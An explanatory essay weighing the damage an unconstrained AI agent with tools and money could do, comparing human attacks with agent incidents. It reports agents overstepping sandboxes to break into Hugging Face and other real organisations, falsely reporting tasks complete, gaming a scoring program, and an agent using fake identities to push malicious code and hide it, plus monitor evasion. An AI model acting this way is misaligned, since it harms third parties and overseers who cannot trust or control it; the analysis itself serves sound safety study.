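# How much damage could an unconstrained AI model do with tools and an unlimited budget?

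## What exactly is being asked?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time, using patterns it learned from an enormous amount of writing. Most people know these models from chat windows, but developers also connect them to software that lets their output run programs, open websites, send messages and spend money. The companies that make the models usually train them to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them. Suppose somebody took a model that exists today, removed the refusals and the filters, and gave it a working computer, a set of passwords and as much money as it could use. How much damage could it do, and would that be more than a determined person could do with the same money?

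The answer depends heavily on what those words mean, beginning with "model".

### Which model, and unconstrained how?

A trained model is a file of weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces from the text it is given. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Developers of closed models keep the file private, and outsiders use the model through an API, an interface programs use to send requests to a service and get replies.

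*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. The developer cannot recall the copies, see what people do with them, or prevent fine-tuning, a relatively cheap round of further training that users can apply to remove the model's refusals. The developer of a closed model can in principle read the traffic, block a request or close an account. These measures against misuse, together with the trained refusals, are called safeguards.

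An unconstrained model is one that pursues a harmful goal without refusing and without filters blocking it. Users can remove the constraints on an open-weight model themselves. With a closed model, somebody has to trick the safeguards, steal the weights or persuade the developer to lift the restrictions. Developers do lift some restrictions for chosen customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same underlying model, with Fable open to everybody and Mythos only to organisations that pass a vetting programme. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's filters block requests for such things as penetration testing and attack code, along with most biology research, and a weaker Claude model answers instead. Vetted organisations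 can therefore use abilities that are blocked for everybody else. When the company launched an earlier version of the pair in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* conceded that without safeguards the model's capabilities "could be misused to cause serious damage", but did not quantify that damage.

The ranking of the strongest models changes every few weeks. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines nine tests into one index, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead with 59, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The best open-weight model on the October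 index, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 12 points behind the leading closed model. Moonshot had not yet published its weights then but has since done so, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, and the French company Mistral has published the weights of its Large 4.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Price per million tokens, input / output |
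|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | closed | $8 / $40 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | closed, vetted customers only | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | closed | $8 / $40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | closed | $4 / $20 from 1 December 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | open | $2 / $10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | open | $0.15 / $0.60 |

The closed models' prices come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The open models' prices come from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家, and apply to using a hosted copy instead of downloading the model. The same list also shows how much a ranking depends on the measure used. It reports votes by users who compare anonymous answers, and in the last week of November Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first and Fable 5.2 eighth.

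Neither ranking measures the capacity for harm. OpenAI does try to measure it for its own models, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that it rates GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol "Critical" for cybersecurity. In early tests, both were easier to talk out of their rules than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted their refusals before release. A constrained closed model can therefore become an unconstrained one if a user persuades it to ignore its rules.

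### How text turns into action

A model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that supplies tools, keeps notes and runs the model in a loop. A model running in such a loop without anyone approving each step is an agent.

Suppose somebody asks an agent to free space on a nearly full computer. The harness sends the model this goal and a description of the tools it may use. The model outputs a command that lists the largest folders. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back. The model then outputs a command to delete one of those folders, and the harness runs that too. The cycle continues until the model reports that the job is done or the harness reaches a limit on time or money. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* calls this cycle "Ask → Act → Report".

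Long jobs are difficult for this arrangement because the accumulated text grows until the model loses track of it or it no longer fits. One remedy, which Newport explains in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, is for the main loop to give a single step to a second loop. The second loop starts without the accumulated text, completes the step and returns only the result. It can also divide its step among further loops, so one goal can lead to many loops, with no obvious limit on their number except cost.

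What an agent can reach depends on its tools.

- A terminal is a text window in which typed commands run programs. With one, an agent can read and change files, install software, write programs of its own and connect to other machines, as far as the permissions of its user account allow.
- An API key is a string of characters that identifies a paying customer to an online service. A program that holds one can rent servers, send email in bulk or call another language model, and the bill goes to the key's owner.
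- A browser opens up the sites that companies build for people: webmail, social networks, marketplaces, sign-up forms.
- A payment method, whether a card or a cryptocurrency wallet, lets the agent buy things, including other people's work.

Rented servers, API keys, website accounts and payment cards all depend on companies that can cut them off, so a plan that takes weeks could lose them partway through. No company can close a terminal on a machine the operator owns, or a cryptocurrency wallet whose private keys the operator holds.

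### Three kinds of unlimited budget

"Unlimited budget" could mean unlimited tokens. More tokens would allow longer runs, more agents working in parallel, and a thousand different attempts on the same target. At $40 per million output tokens, $1 million buys 25 billion of them from GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2. If the first hundred attempts fail, whether thousands more would succeed depends on the model and the task.

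An unlimited budget could also mean unlimited computing hardware. Someone who owns the chips can run an open-weight model without any provider seeing the traffic, and can train it further. Some harms need little hardware. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) broke past disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and fake-image campaigns into the texts, pictures and recordings each required, and measured how much computing a small open model would use to make them. Nearly all the campaigns' material could be made on consumer-grade hardware. Ten older chips, available second-hand for some thousands of dollars, were enough even for the high estimates. His simulation covers only producing the material, though, and Puri grants that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry out the campaigns. Training a model from scratch costs much more. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training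 Llama 2, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2023, took around $6 million in rented computing.

The third meaning is unlimited cash, which can pay for things other than computing, such as laboratory equipment, premises, contractors, stolen passwords and bribes. A person can spend cash at least as well as an agent can, so it increases the damage either could do, while unlimited tokens and hardware mostly help the agent.

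### Who wants the harm?

A model can do damage because somebody tells it to. The standard example is ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity. A model could also adopt a harmful aim that nobody gave it, or do damage while pursuing some other goal. For example, an agent asked to clean up a disk might delete the family photographs.

The serious incidents of 2026 look most like that last case. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, saw Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol engage in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations" during testing. Among other things, the models tried to trick people into putting malicious code into a public software project. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company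 that hosts open-weight models. Commentators disagree about how much of this to attribute to the models. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the Hugging Face break-in the clearest warning shot so far about AI's agency and intelligence, and links to an article whose title denies that the models went "rogue". Newport mainly blames the people who build the harness, and considers it plain negligence to add hacking tools and let the loop run unwatched for days.

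The dispute matters less to the size of the damage than it seems to, because the hypothetical assumes a harmful goal. The disputed incidents give a rough lower bound on the damage, since nobody had set those systems to do as much harm as possible. How likely a model is to turn harmful unprompted is a separate question.

### A scale of damage

Words like "serious" and "catastrophic" cover too much, so a rough scale helps. It has four levels.

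1. Nuisance: spam, a defaced website, a lost afternoon.
2. Serious harm to one organisation: a firm that loses its customers' records or cannot work for weeks.
3. Losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, or disruption of essential services such as hospitals, electricity or payments.
4. Mass casualties, or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems.

The scale counts all the damage that one operation causes. Ten thousand small frauds by one network of agents can add up to level 3 even though each victim suffers only a level 1 or 2 loss. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion for total losses in 2023 to business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. One actor responsible for a tenth of those losses would be at level 3.

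The gaps between levels differ in size. Going from level 2 to level 3 may only take repetition, which more tokens make possible. Level 4 probably requires things that repetition can't supply, such as physical materials or a way to survive a determined effort to switch the system off.

### More damage than what?

The question mixes three cases. In the first, the model works alone after somebody sets the goal, pays and walks away. In the second, a person has money, a search engine and criminal contacts but no model. In the third, a person works with a model, picks the target, notices when the model goes wrong and does the parts it cannot do. The difference between the second and third cases is called uplift.

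Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer another, though people often quote it as if it did. An agent that fails to finish an attack by itself may still save a skilled attacker weeks. When a novice does well with a model's help, the novice may have supplied the judgement that the model lacked. A model that beats experts at finding software flaws may still be unable to run an extortion business.

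Kapoor and colleagues distinguish these by marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing means allow. They apply the idea to open-weight models, where the existing means may be web search, older software or closed models. They propose assessing marginal risk in six steps. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, establishes how much of that harm already occurs, identifies existing defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. When they checked seven existing studies of misuse against these steps, six were incomplete. They note that this does not make the six wrong, but none of them shows by itself that open models had made society less safe.

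Absolute harm can be high when marginal harm is low, and the reverse. A model's accurate description of a dangerous pathogen adds little if the same facts are on public websites, however alarming it looks. Sexual images of real people made without their consent do far less harm per incident than a mass-casualty attack, and photo-editing software made them possible long ago. But open image models let people with no skill produce them of anyone they choose, and Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk is considerable.

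Suppose (the figures are invented) that 100 people in the world are both willing and able to mount a level 3 attack, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of carrying one out in a given year. That gives an average of one attack a year. If a model raises the number of such people to 1,000, each with the same chance, the expected number of attacks rises to ten a year, but the estimate of maximum damage stays the same because the worst single attack is no worse than before.

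The result also depends on the baseline. A new release may add almost nothing compared with last month's open-weight model, even though the whole series may have added a great deal compared with a world without such models. Kapoor and colleagues allow for different baselines and warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, since its safeguards can fail.

Their framework covers only intentional misuse, so it leaves out harm that nobody asked for, and they explicitly set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over. It therefore misses half of level 4. Their February 2024 judgement that automated searches for software flaws posed a low marginal risk is also dated. They based it partly on knowing of no case in which attackers had successfully used open models for this, and they assumed that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. The models in the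 table above are a good reason to recheck that assumption. The method still holds, and its second step, assessing the harm that people already do without any model, has to come before any estimate of what a model adds.

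## How much damage can a determined person with money do without AI?

Most attackers leave few records, but four cases are better documented, through court papers, leaked chats, company accounts and interviews with members of a sect. The attackers range from three young programmers to a military unit. All four cases are famous, so they give a fair idea of what people have managed to do but little idea of how often anyone tries.

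### Mirai: three programmers

In the summer and autumn of 2016, the American programmers Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman built Mirai, a botnet of wireless cameras, home routers and digital video recorders. A botnet is a large set of computers that someone has infected and controls without the owners' knowledge. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*, the three men searched such devices for known and undisclosed flaws. They then used the devices for denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send traffic to one target until its connection fails. They were 20 or 21 when they pleaded guilty in 2017.

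Mirai's creators needed little time or money, since the botnet ran on other people's devices. Jha wrote the control code around July, according to the plea agreement quoted in eWeek's *Mirai IoT Botnet Creators Plead Guilty for Roles in Cyber-Attacks*. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and had 200,000 to 300,000 by the end of September. According to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, the services it temporarily crippled included the hosting company OVH, the internet infrastructure company Dyn and the news site Krebs on Security. The attacks on OVH were the largest on public record at the time. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) followed the botnet for seven months and concluded that novice techniques could take over enough cheap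 devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets.

That autumn Jha posted the source code on a criminal forum, and other criminals began running their own versions. The peak of 600,000 infected devices came at the end of November, so it probably includes machines the three never controlled.

This is level 2 on the damage scale many times over. The three could probably have done worse, but they seem to have had other aims. Jha had spent nearly two years knocking his local university's coursework portal offline for days at a time. After Mirai, he and Norman infected about 100,000 more devices, mostly in the United States, and used them to fake clicks on advertisements, a fraud that makes money only while nobody notices it. All three avoided prison by helping the FBI with other cases, according to SecurityWeek (2018).

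### Conti: a criminal firm

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Conti, a Russian-speaking group, was among the largest ransomware businesses until February 2022, when a Ukrainian security researcher published its internal chats in response to Russia's invasion. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 168,000 of the messages and traced payments on Bitcoin's public ledger.

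Conti looked like a medium-sized company. Krebs on Security (2022) counted more than 100 salaried employees, and a human resources department constantly interviewed candidates. One manager's budget covered 81 people, including 16 reverse engineers and a four-person team that researched targets, at $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. Gray and colleagues found $77.9 million of income and $31.2 million of expenses, mostly salaries. Both totals are incomplete. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, put Conti's proceeds at $180 million in 2021 alone. The difference between income and expenses was not all profit, because much of the ransom money went to affiliates, outside hackers who used Conti's software to break into victims' systems.

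The group mostly targeted companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. It also attacked Ireland's national health service, despite its own rule against attacking healthcare. Both the money involved and the attack on hospitals put it at level 3.

Conti's main weakness was its dependence on so many people. It advertised on ordinary Russian job sites, and managers told some recruits that the firm tested the security of big clients. Workers asked why they were paid in cryptocurrency and why nobody would name their employer. In August 2021 a disgruntled affiliate leaked the training manuals. The Intercept (2022) reports that on 21 February 2022, before the big leak, Conti told its staff that the boss had gone into hiding, that it could not pay everyone, and that they should take two or three months off. Its successful attacks were also often smaller than it claimed. Dark Reading's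 *What the Conti Ransomware Group Data Leak Tells Us* notes that Conti regularly told victims it had all their data when it had only a fraction. It also had trouble turning its cryptocurrency into cash.

The profit motive also limited the damage. A ransomware gang needs victims who can still pay, and it has to be able to undo at least some of what it did.

### NotPetya: a military unit

NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released on 27 June 2017, had no such limit. It displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had kept no record of the decryption keys, so victims who paid could not recover their files. The makers wanted to paralyse Ukraine's banks, firms and government. They got in through an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used for tax reporting. The malware then spread automatically from network to network, partly using code that a hacking group had leaked from the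 US National Security Agency (NSA) two months earlier.

*Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020) describes an indictment that accuses four officers of writing parts of NotPetya. The full operation surely involved more people, and its budget is unknown. The officers' unit is also accused of attacks on Ukraine's power grid, the French election and the 2018 Winter Olympics.

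In February 2018 the White House said the attack had caused "billions of dollars in damage" (Insurance Journal, 2018). The usual total of $10 billion comes from a White House estimate. Nobody has published a breakdown of that estimate, but two attempts to add up the losses give an idea of how reliable it is.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) lists eight public companies outside Ukraine and Russia whose costs were stated in company filings or news reports. Together they lost about $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. The paper estimates that these firms' customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits because deliveries and supplies failed to arrive. The sum, $9.1 billion, is close to the usual figure, but that may be a coincidence. There is no sign that the White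 House counted customers' lost profits, and some of those profits may have gone to competitors.

Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and researcher, used insurance claims and company disclosures instead. Writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, he could attribute $4.9 billion to known victims. That includes $1.7 billion for Merck, well above the company's own figure. His $560 million figure for Ukraine rests on what *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* describes as the finance minister's "boldest" assumption, with no method behind it. A few billion dollars of direct loss is well supported, and $10 billion is plausible but unproven.

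Johansmeyer thinks people exaggerate the damage from NotPetya. He argues that the world absorbed it easily and that even Ukraine lost at most half a per cent of its annual output. That is a reasonable point about national economies, but it doesn't capture the harm to organisations such as a hospital system in Pennsylvania, which lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week. NotPetya belongs firmly in level 3.

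NotPetya probably doesn't show the most damage a state hacking unit could do. The attackers were targeting Ukraine, but the malware reached more than 60 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank. A state has reason to avoid that kind of spread. An attacker who wanted to do as much harm as possible would not, and could start with something more widely used than Ukrainian tax software.

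### Aum Shinrikyo: a rich group that wanted mass death

The closest historical match to the hypothetical is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets usually estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. It spent about five years trying to make chemical and biological weapons.

The sect's sarin, a nerve agent, worked, but much less well than intended. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* lists three releases within a year. In March 1994 the sect tried to assassinate the leader of a rival group, but the sprayer malfunctioned and contaminated its operators. In June an attack in Matsumoto killed seven people. In March 1995 the attack on the Tokyo underground killed 13 and injured more than 5,500. Police raided the sect two days later, and the arrests ended the programme.

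The sect's biological programme failed outright, and as far as anyone knows, its attempts to spread disease killed nobody. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed key members, some of them on death row. He blamed a lack of tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he argued in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), but with biology you "need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab."

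Aum had a large budget, scientists, several years and a sincere wish to kill on a huge scale, but its two lethal attacks killed 20 people. After Tokyo, several American politicians and scholars predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). None came. This is only partly reassuring, because Aum is one group, its mistakes were partly its own, and a better-run group might have got further.

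### RAND's five classes of attacker

A common scale makes it easier to compare these groups with each other, and later with a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC) to help AI companies decide whom they need to protect their models against. The staff and budget for each class are upper limits for a single operation.

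| Class | Who it includes | Staff and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | One capable person, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone; skilled groups making a moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, rich terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
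| OC4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

Conti fits OC3. The manager's 81 staff cost about $1.8 million a year, more than the class allows for one operation, but their work supported attacks on many victims. The NotPetya unit looks like OC4. According to RAND, members of that class can mount more than 100 such operations a year. Mirai's creators fall somewhere between OC2 and OC3. Aum counts as a rich terrorist group, but that placement is of little use because the classes describe an attacker's ability to break into a defended computer system, and Aum's difficulty was with bacteria.

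The classes don't rank attackers by damage either. Three people with almost no budget produced record-breaking attacks because hundreds of thousands of devices had almost no protection. OC5 capability matters when the target is very well defended.

OC5 describes an attacker with $1 billion, a thousand experts, and infrastructure and access that a state has built up over many years. An unlimited budget exceeds the $1 billion, but money can buy some of the rest only slowly and some of it not at all, so a budget alone doesn't make a model an OC5 attacker. It makes more sense to classify a model by the targets it can break into.

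### Are people who are both able and willing simply rare?

One popular explanation for the rarity of the worst harms is that few people have both the skill and the desire to cause them. As an invented example, suppose that one person in 10,000 could carry out a certain attack and one in 10,000 would want to. If the two traits are unrelated, one person in 100 million has both, or about 80 people in a world of eight billion. There would be fewer if the years of training needed for the attack also gave people a career to lose. If a model gave everyone the ability, the number would rise from 80 to 800,000.

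Conti's recruitment supports the argument. The group lied to programmers about their work, presumably because it couldn't find enough who would do it knowingly. Aum supports the argument too, at least in biology, where the group was willing to do far more than it was able to.

But the intention and the ability don't have to belong to the same person. Conti's leaders paid salaries to people with the skills to carry out their plans. People can also use code that others wrote. After Jha posted Mirai's code, strangers who couldn't have written it could use it, and the NotPetya team used code that the NSA had developed for its own purposes. Some attacks are hard even for people who seem to have everything they need. Aum had willing scientists and money and still failed. Police, bad luck and faulty equipment also prevent harm.

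The argument explains level 4 better than level 3. Ransomware victims paid more than $600 million in 2021, according to Chainalysis figures that Gray and colleagues cite, so plenty of people were both able and willing to extort companies. Mass killing offers no comparable income, and far fewer people seem to want to do it.

An unconstrained model would escape some of the limits that held these groups back. The hypothetical gives it a harmful goal and unlimited money, so it wouldn't need its victims to pay and would lack Conti's reason for leaving them able to recover. Copies of the model would need no salaries and no cover story about testing big clients, and they wouldn't leak the training manuals to a forum over a pay dispute. Fear of arrest wouldn't deter the model, though it may still deter the person who launches it.

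An AI model would still face other limits. Software that spreads by itself can escape its maker's control, whoever wrote it. An attack run by a model still needs servers, accounts and payments, which leave traces. Tests can show whether a model has the skill, but tacit knowledge is harder to judge. A model may have absorbed more written biology than Aum's scientists ever read, and laboratory trials have begun to measure how much a model's advice helps a beginner, but somebody still has to do the lab work. A model with Aum's money could hire people for that, but it would have to deceive them or find willing ones, as Conti did.

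## What have agents done when let loose with tools?

In April 2023, someone tried roughly this scenario with a far weaker model. They used an early open-source harness called Auto-GPT to run an agent named ChaosGPT, told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, and set it to keep going until it had finished.

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that the agent, ChaosGPT, searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and used Twitter to try to attract followers. It also started a second agent, running on the GPT-3.5 model, to do more research on weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming, which had no effect, and then went back to searching. When Vice wrote about it,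 ChaosGPT's campaign had produced only two tweets from an account with 19 followers, which falls short of even level 1 on the damage scale.

In 2024 an experimenter built unrestricted agents on Command R+, an open-weight model that its maker, Cohere, advertised as capable of using tools. This meant that an agent without refusals no longer depended on a company that could close the user's account, though the experimenter described the work as basically playing with the model.

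We can't learn much about current models from either experiment. But ChaosGPT remains the best-known case of someone asking an agent to do as much harm as possible. In the far more serious incidents of 2026, the agents were supposed to be doing other tasks.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

By early 2026 anyone could set up an agent with a terminal and an email address at home, using free software called OpenClaw. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers interacted with six such agents and were encouraged to try to break them. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own rented virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of a terminal, and could rewrite its own instruction files. Nobody gave the agents a harmful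 goal, but the researchers impersonated owners, invented pretexts and planted instructions in material that the agents would read.

The paper documents eleven failures. Agents followed orders from strangers, gave away private information, wasted computing power in long loops and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking whether the secret was gone. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the machine showed that it hadn't. Some of the researchers' attacks failed. For example, agents refused to help forge an email's sender and rejected some attempts at manipulation. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, so the study can't show how common any of them is.

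The agents also did very little unprompted. OpenClaw can wake an agent every half hour or at a set time, which would let it work towards a goal for days without supervision. The agents almost never used this feature. Instead, they asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously. They needed a lot of human help to set up their email accounts, although an agent occasionally worked through a problem of that size by itself over several hours. Bugs in the scheduling software may explain some of the passivity, but Shapira and colleagues saw no change after fixing them.

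A criminal would have struggled to use these agents, because strangers could take them over and their reports of success were unreliable. Within six months, the problem was no longer that agents were too passive.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut it off from the internet and other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, to measure the models' full ability the company had switched off the filters it uses for customers. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

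The sandboxes had a weak point because all the agents installed software from the same internal server and could leave messages for one another on it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days to study the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 used the server as a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

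They also divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often split them up and passed parts on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had worked on something that originated with that agent. The agents organised themselves in a few days, whereas Conti needed a human resources department to keep about 100 people at work.

METR concludes that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring program worked. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks looked for a way to fool the program. Within hours they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task, but in their messages they assumed the program would also check how they had obtained it. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack.

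In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several groups of its servers. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process the site's datasets, took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Along the way, they used an account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, for storage, and broke into an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal was running.

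The known damage was much smaller than that level of access would suggest. Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of changes to its public models or software, though it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data when Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* appeared. This is around the bottom of level 2 on the damage scale, a serious break-in at one company that didn't cause weeks of downtime. An attacker with the same access who wanted to destroy things could presumably have done worse. How much worse depends on Hugging Face's backups and how quickly it would have noticed.

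OpenAI's own report lists several warnings that the company missed, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. In May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days later. It didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

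METR's account has some limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from it, although METR states that, except where it says otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The records were too long for three people to read, so METR left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, since METR had a copy of the message board. Its explanation of why the agents did things is based on the reasoning text that models produce before they act, which does not always accurately show what determines their behaviour.

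### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 runs. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

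In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that the original search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and says it found nothing else as bad.

All four incidents happened in the same kind of exercise, in which the model had to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Each agent worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had left out the cyber filters it uses in its released products but kept the models' safety training.

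| Model | What it did | Known damage | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | No worse than the others, on a preliminary assessment | Not yet studied in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target | Took credentials and user data, deleted records | Noted that the company was real and carried on |
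| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software | The package ran on 15 systems, and the model entered a security company's database | Kept calling its surroundings a simulation and carried on |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

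Most of this took little skill. The models got in through weak passwords and similar basic faults, and Anthropic says they didn't find or exploit any complex flaws.

In the Mythos 5 run, having no money hindered the model but did not stop it from publishing its package. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn seemed to require a phone number. It looked for a free number and found none. It then tried to get money for one, including by trying out credentials for online payment services and searching for cryptocurrency, but failed. It finally found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. With a prepaid card, it might have avoided much of this work. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

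Anthropic changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had been told they were in a simulation and kept referring to it. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models' behaviour. The September assessment concluded that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

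Anthropic based this partly on reruns, in which it restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. The internal research model, which had stopped by itself in the original run, continued the attack in most of its reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

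Anthropic then built simulated versions of these situations. In a copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did similar things roughly 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The 30 per cent is hard to interpret because this time they were right.

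Anthropic did the reruns and simulations itself, on its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. But Anthropic did publish findings that reflect badly on it. For example, a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it would have concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real.

### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, to create conditions like those of a human attacker. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted exercises on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs.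 Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often agents take such actions.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run what it had written. Separately, an agent left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

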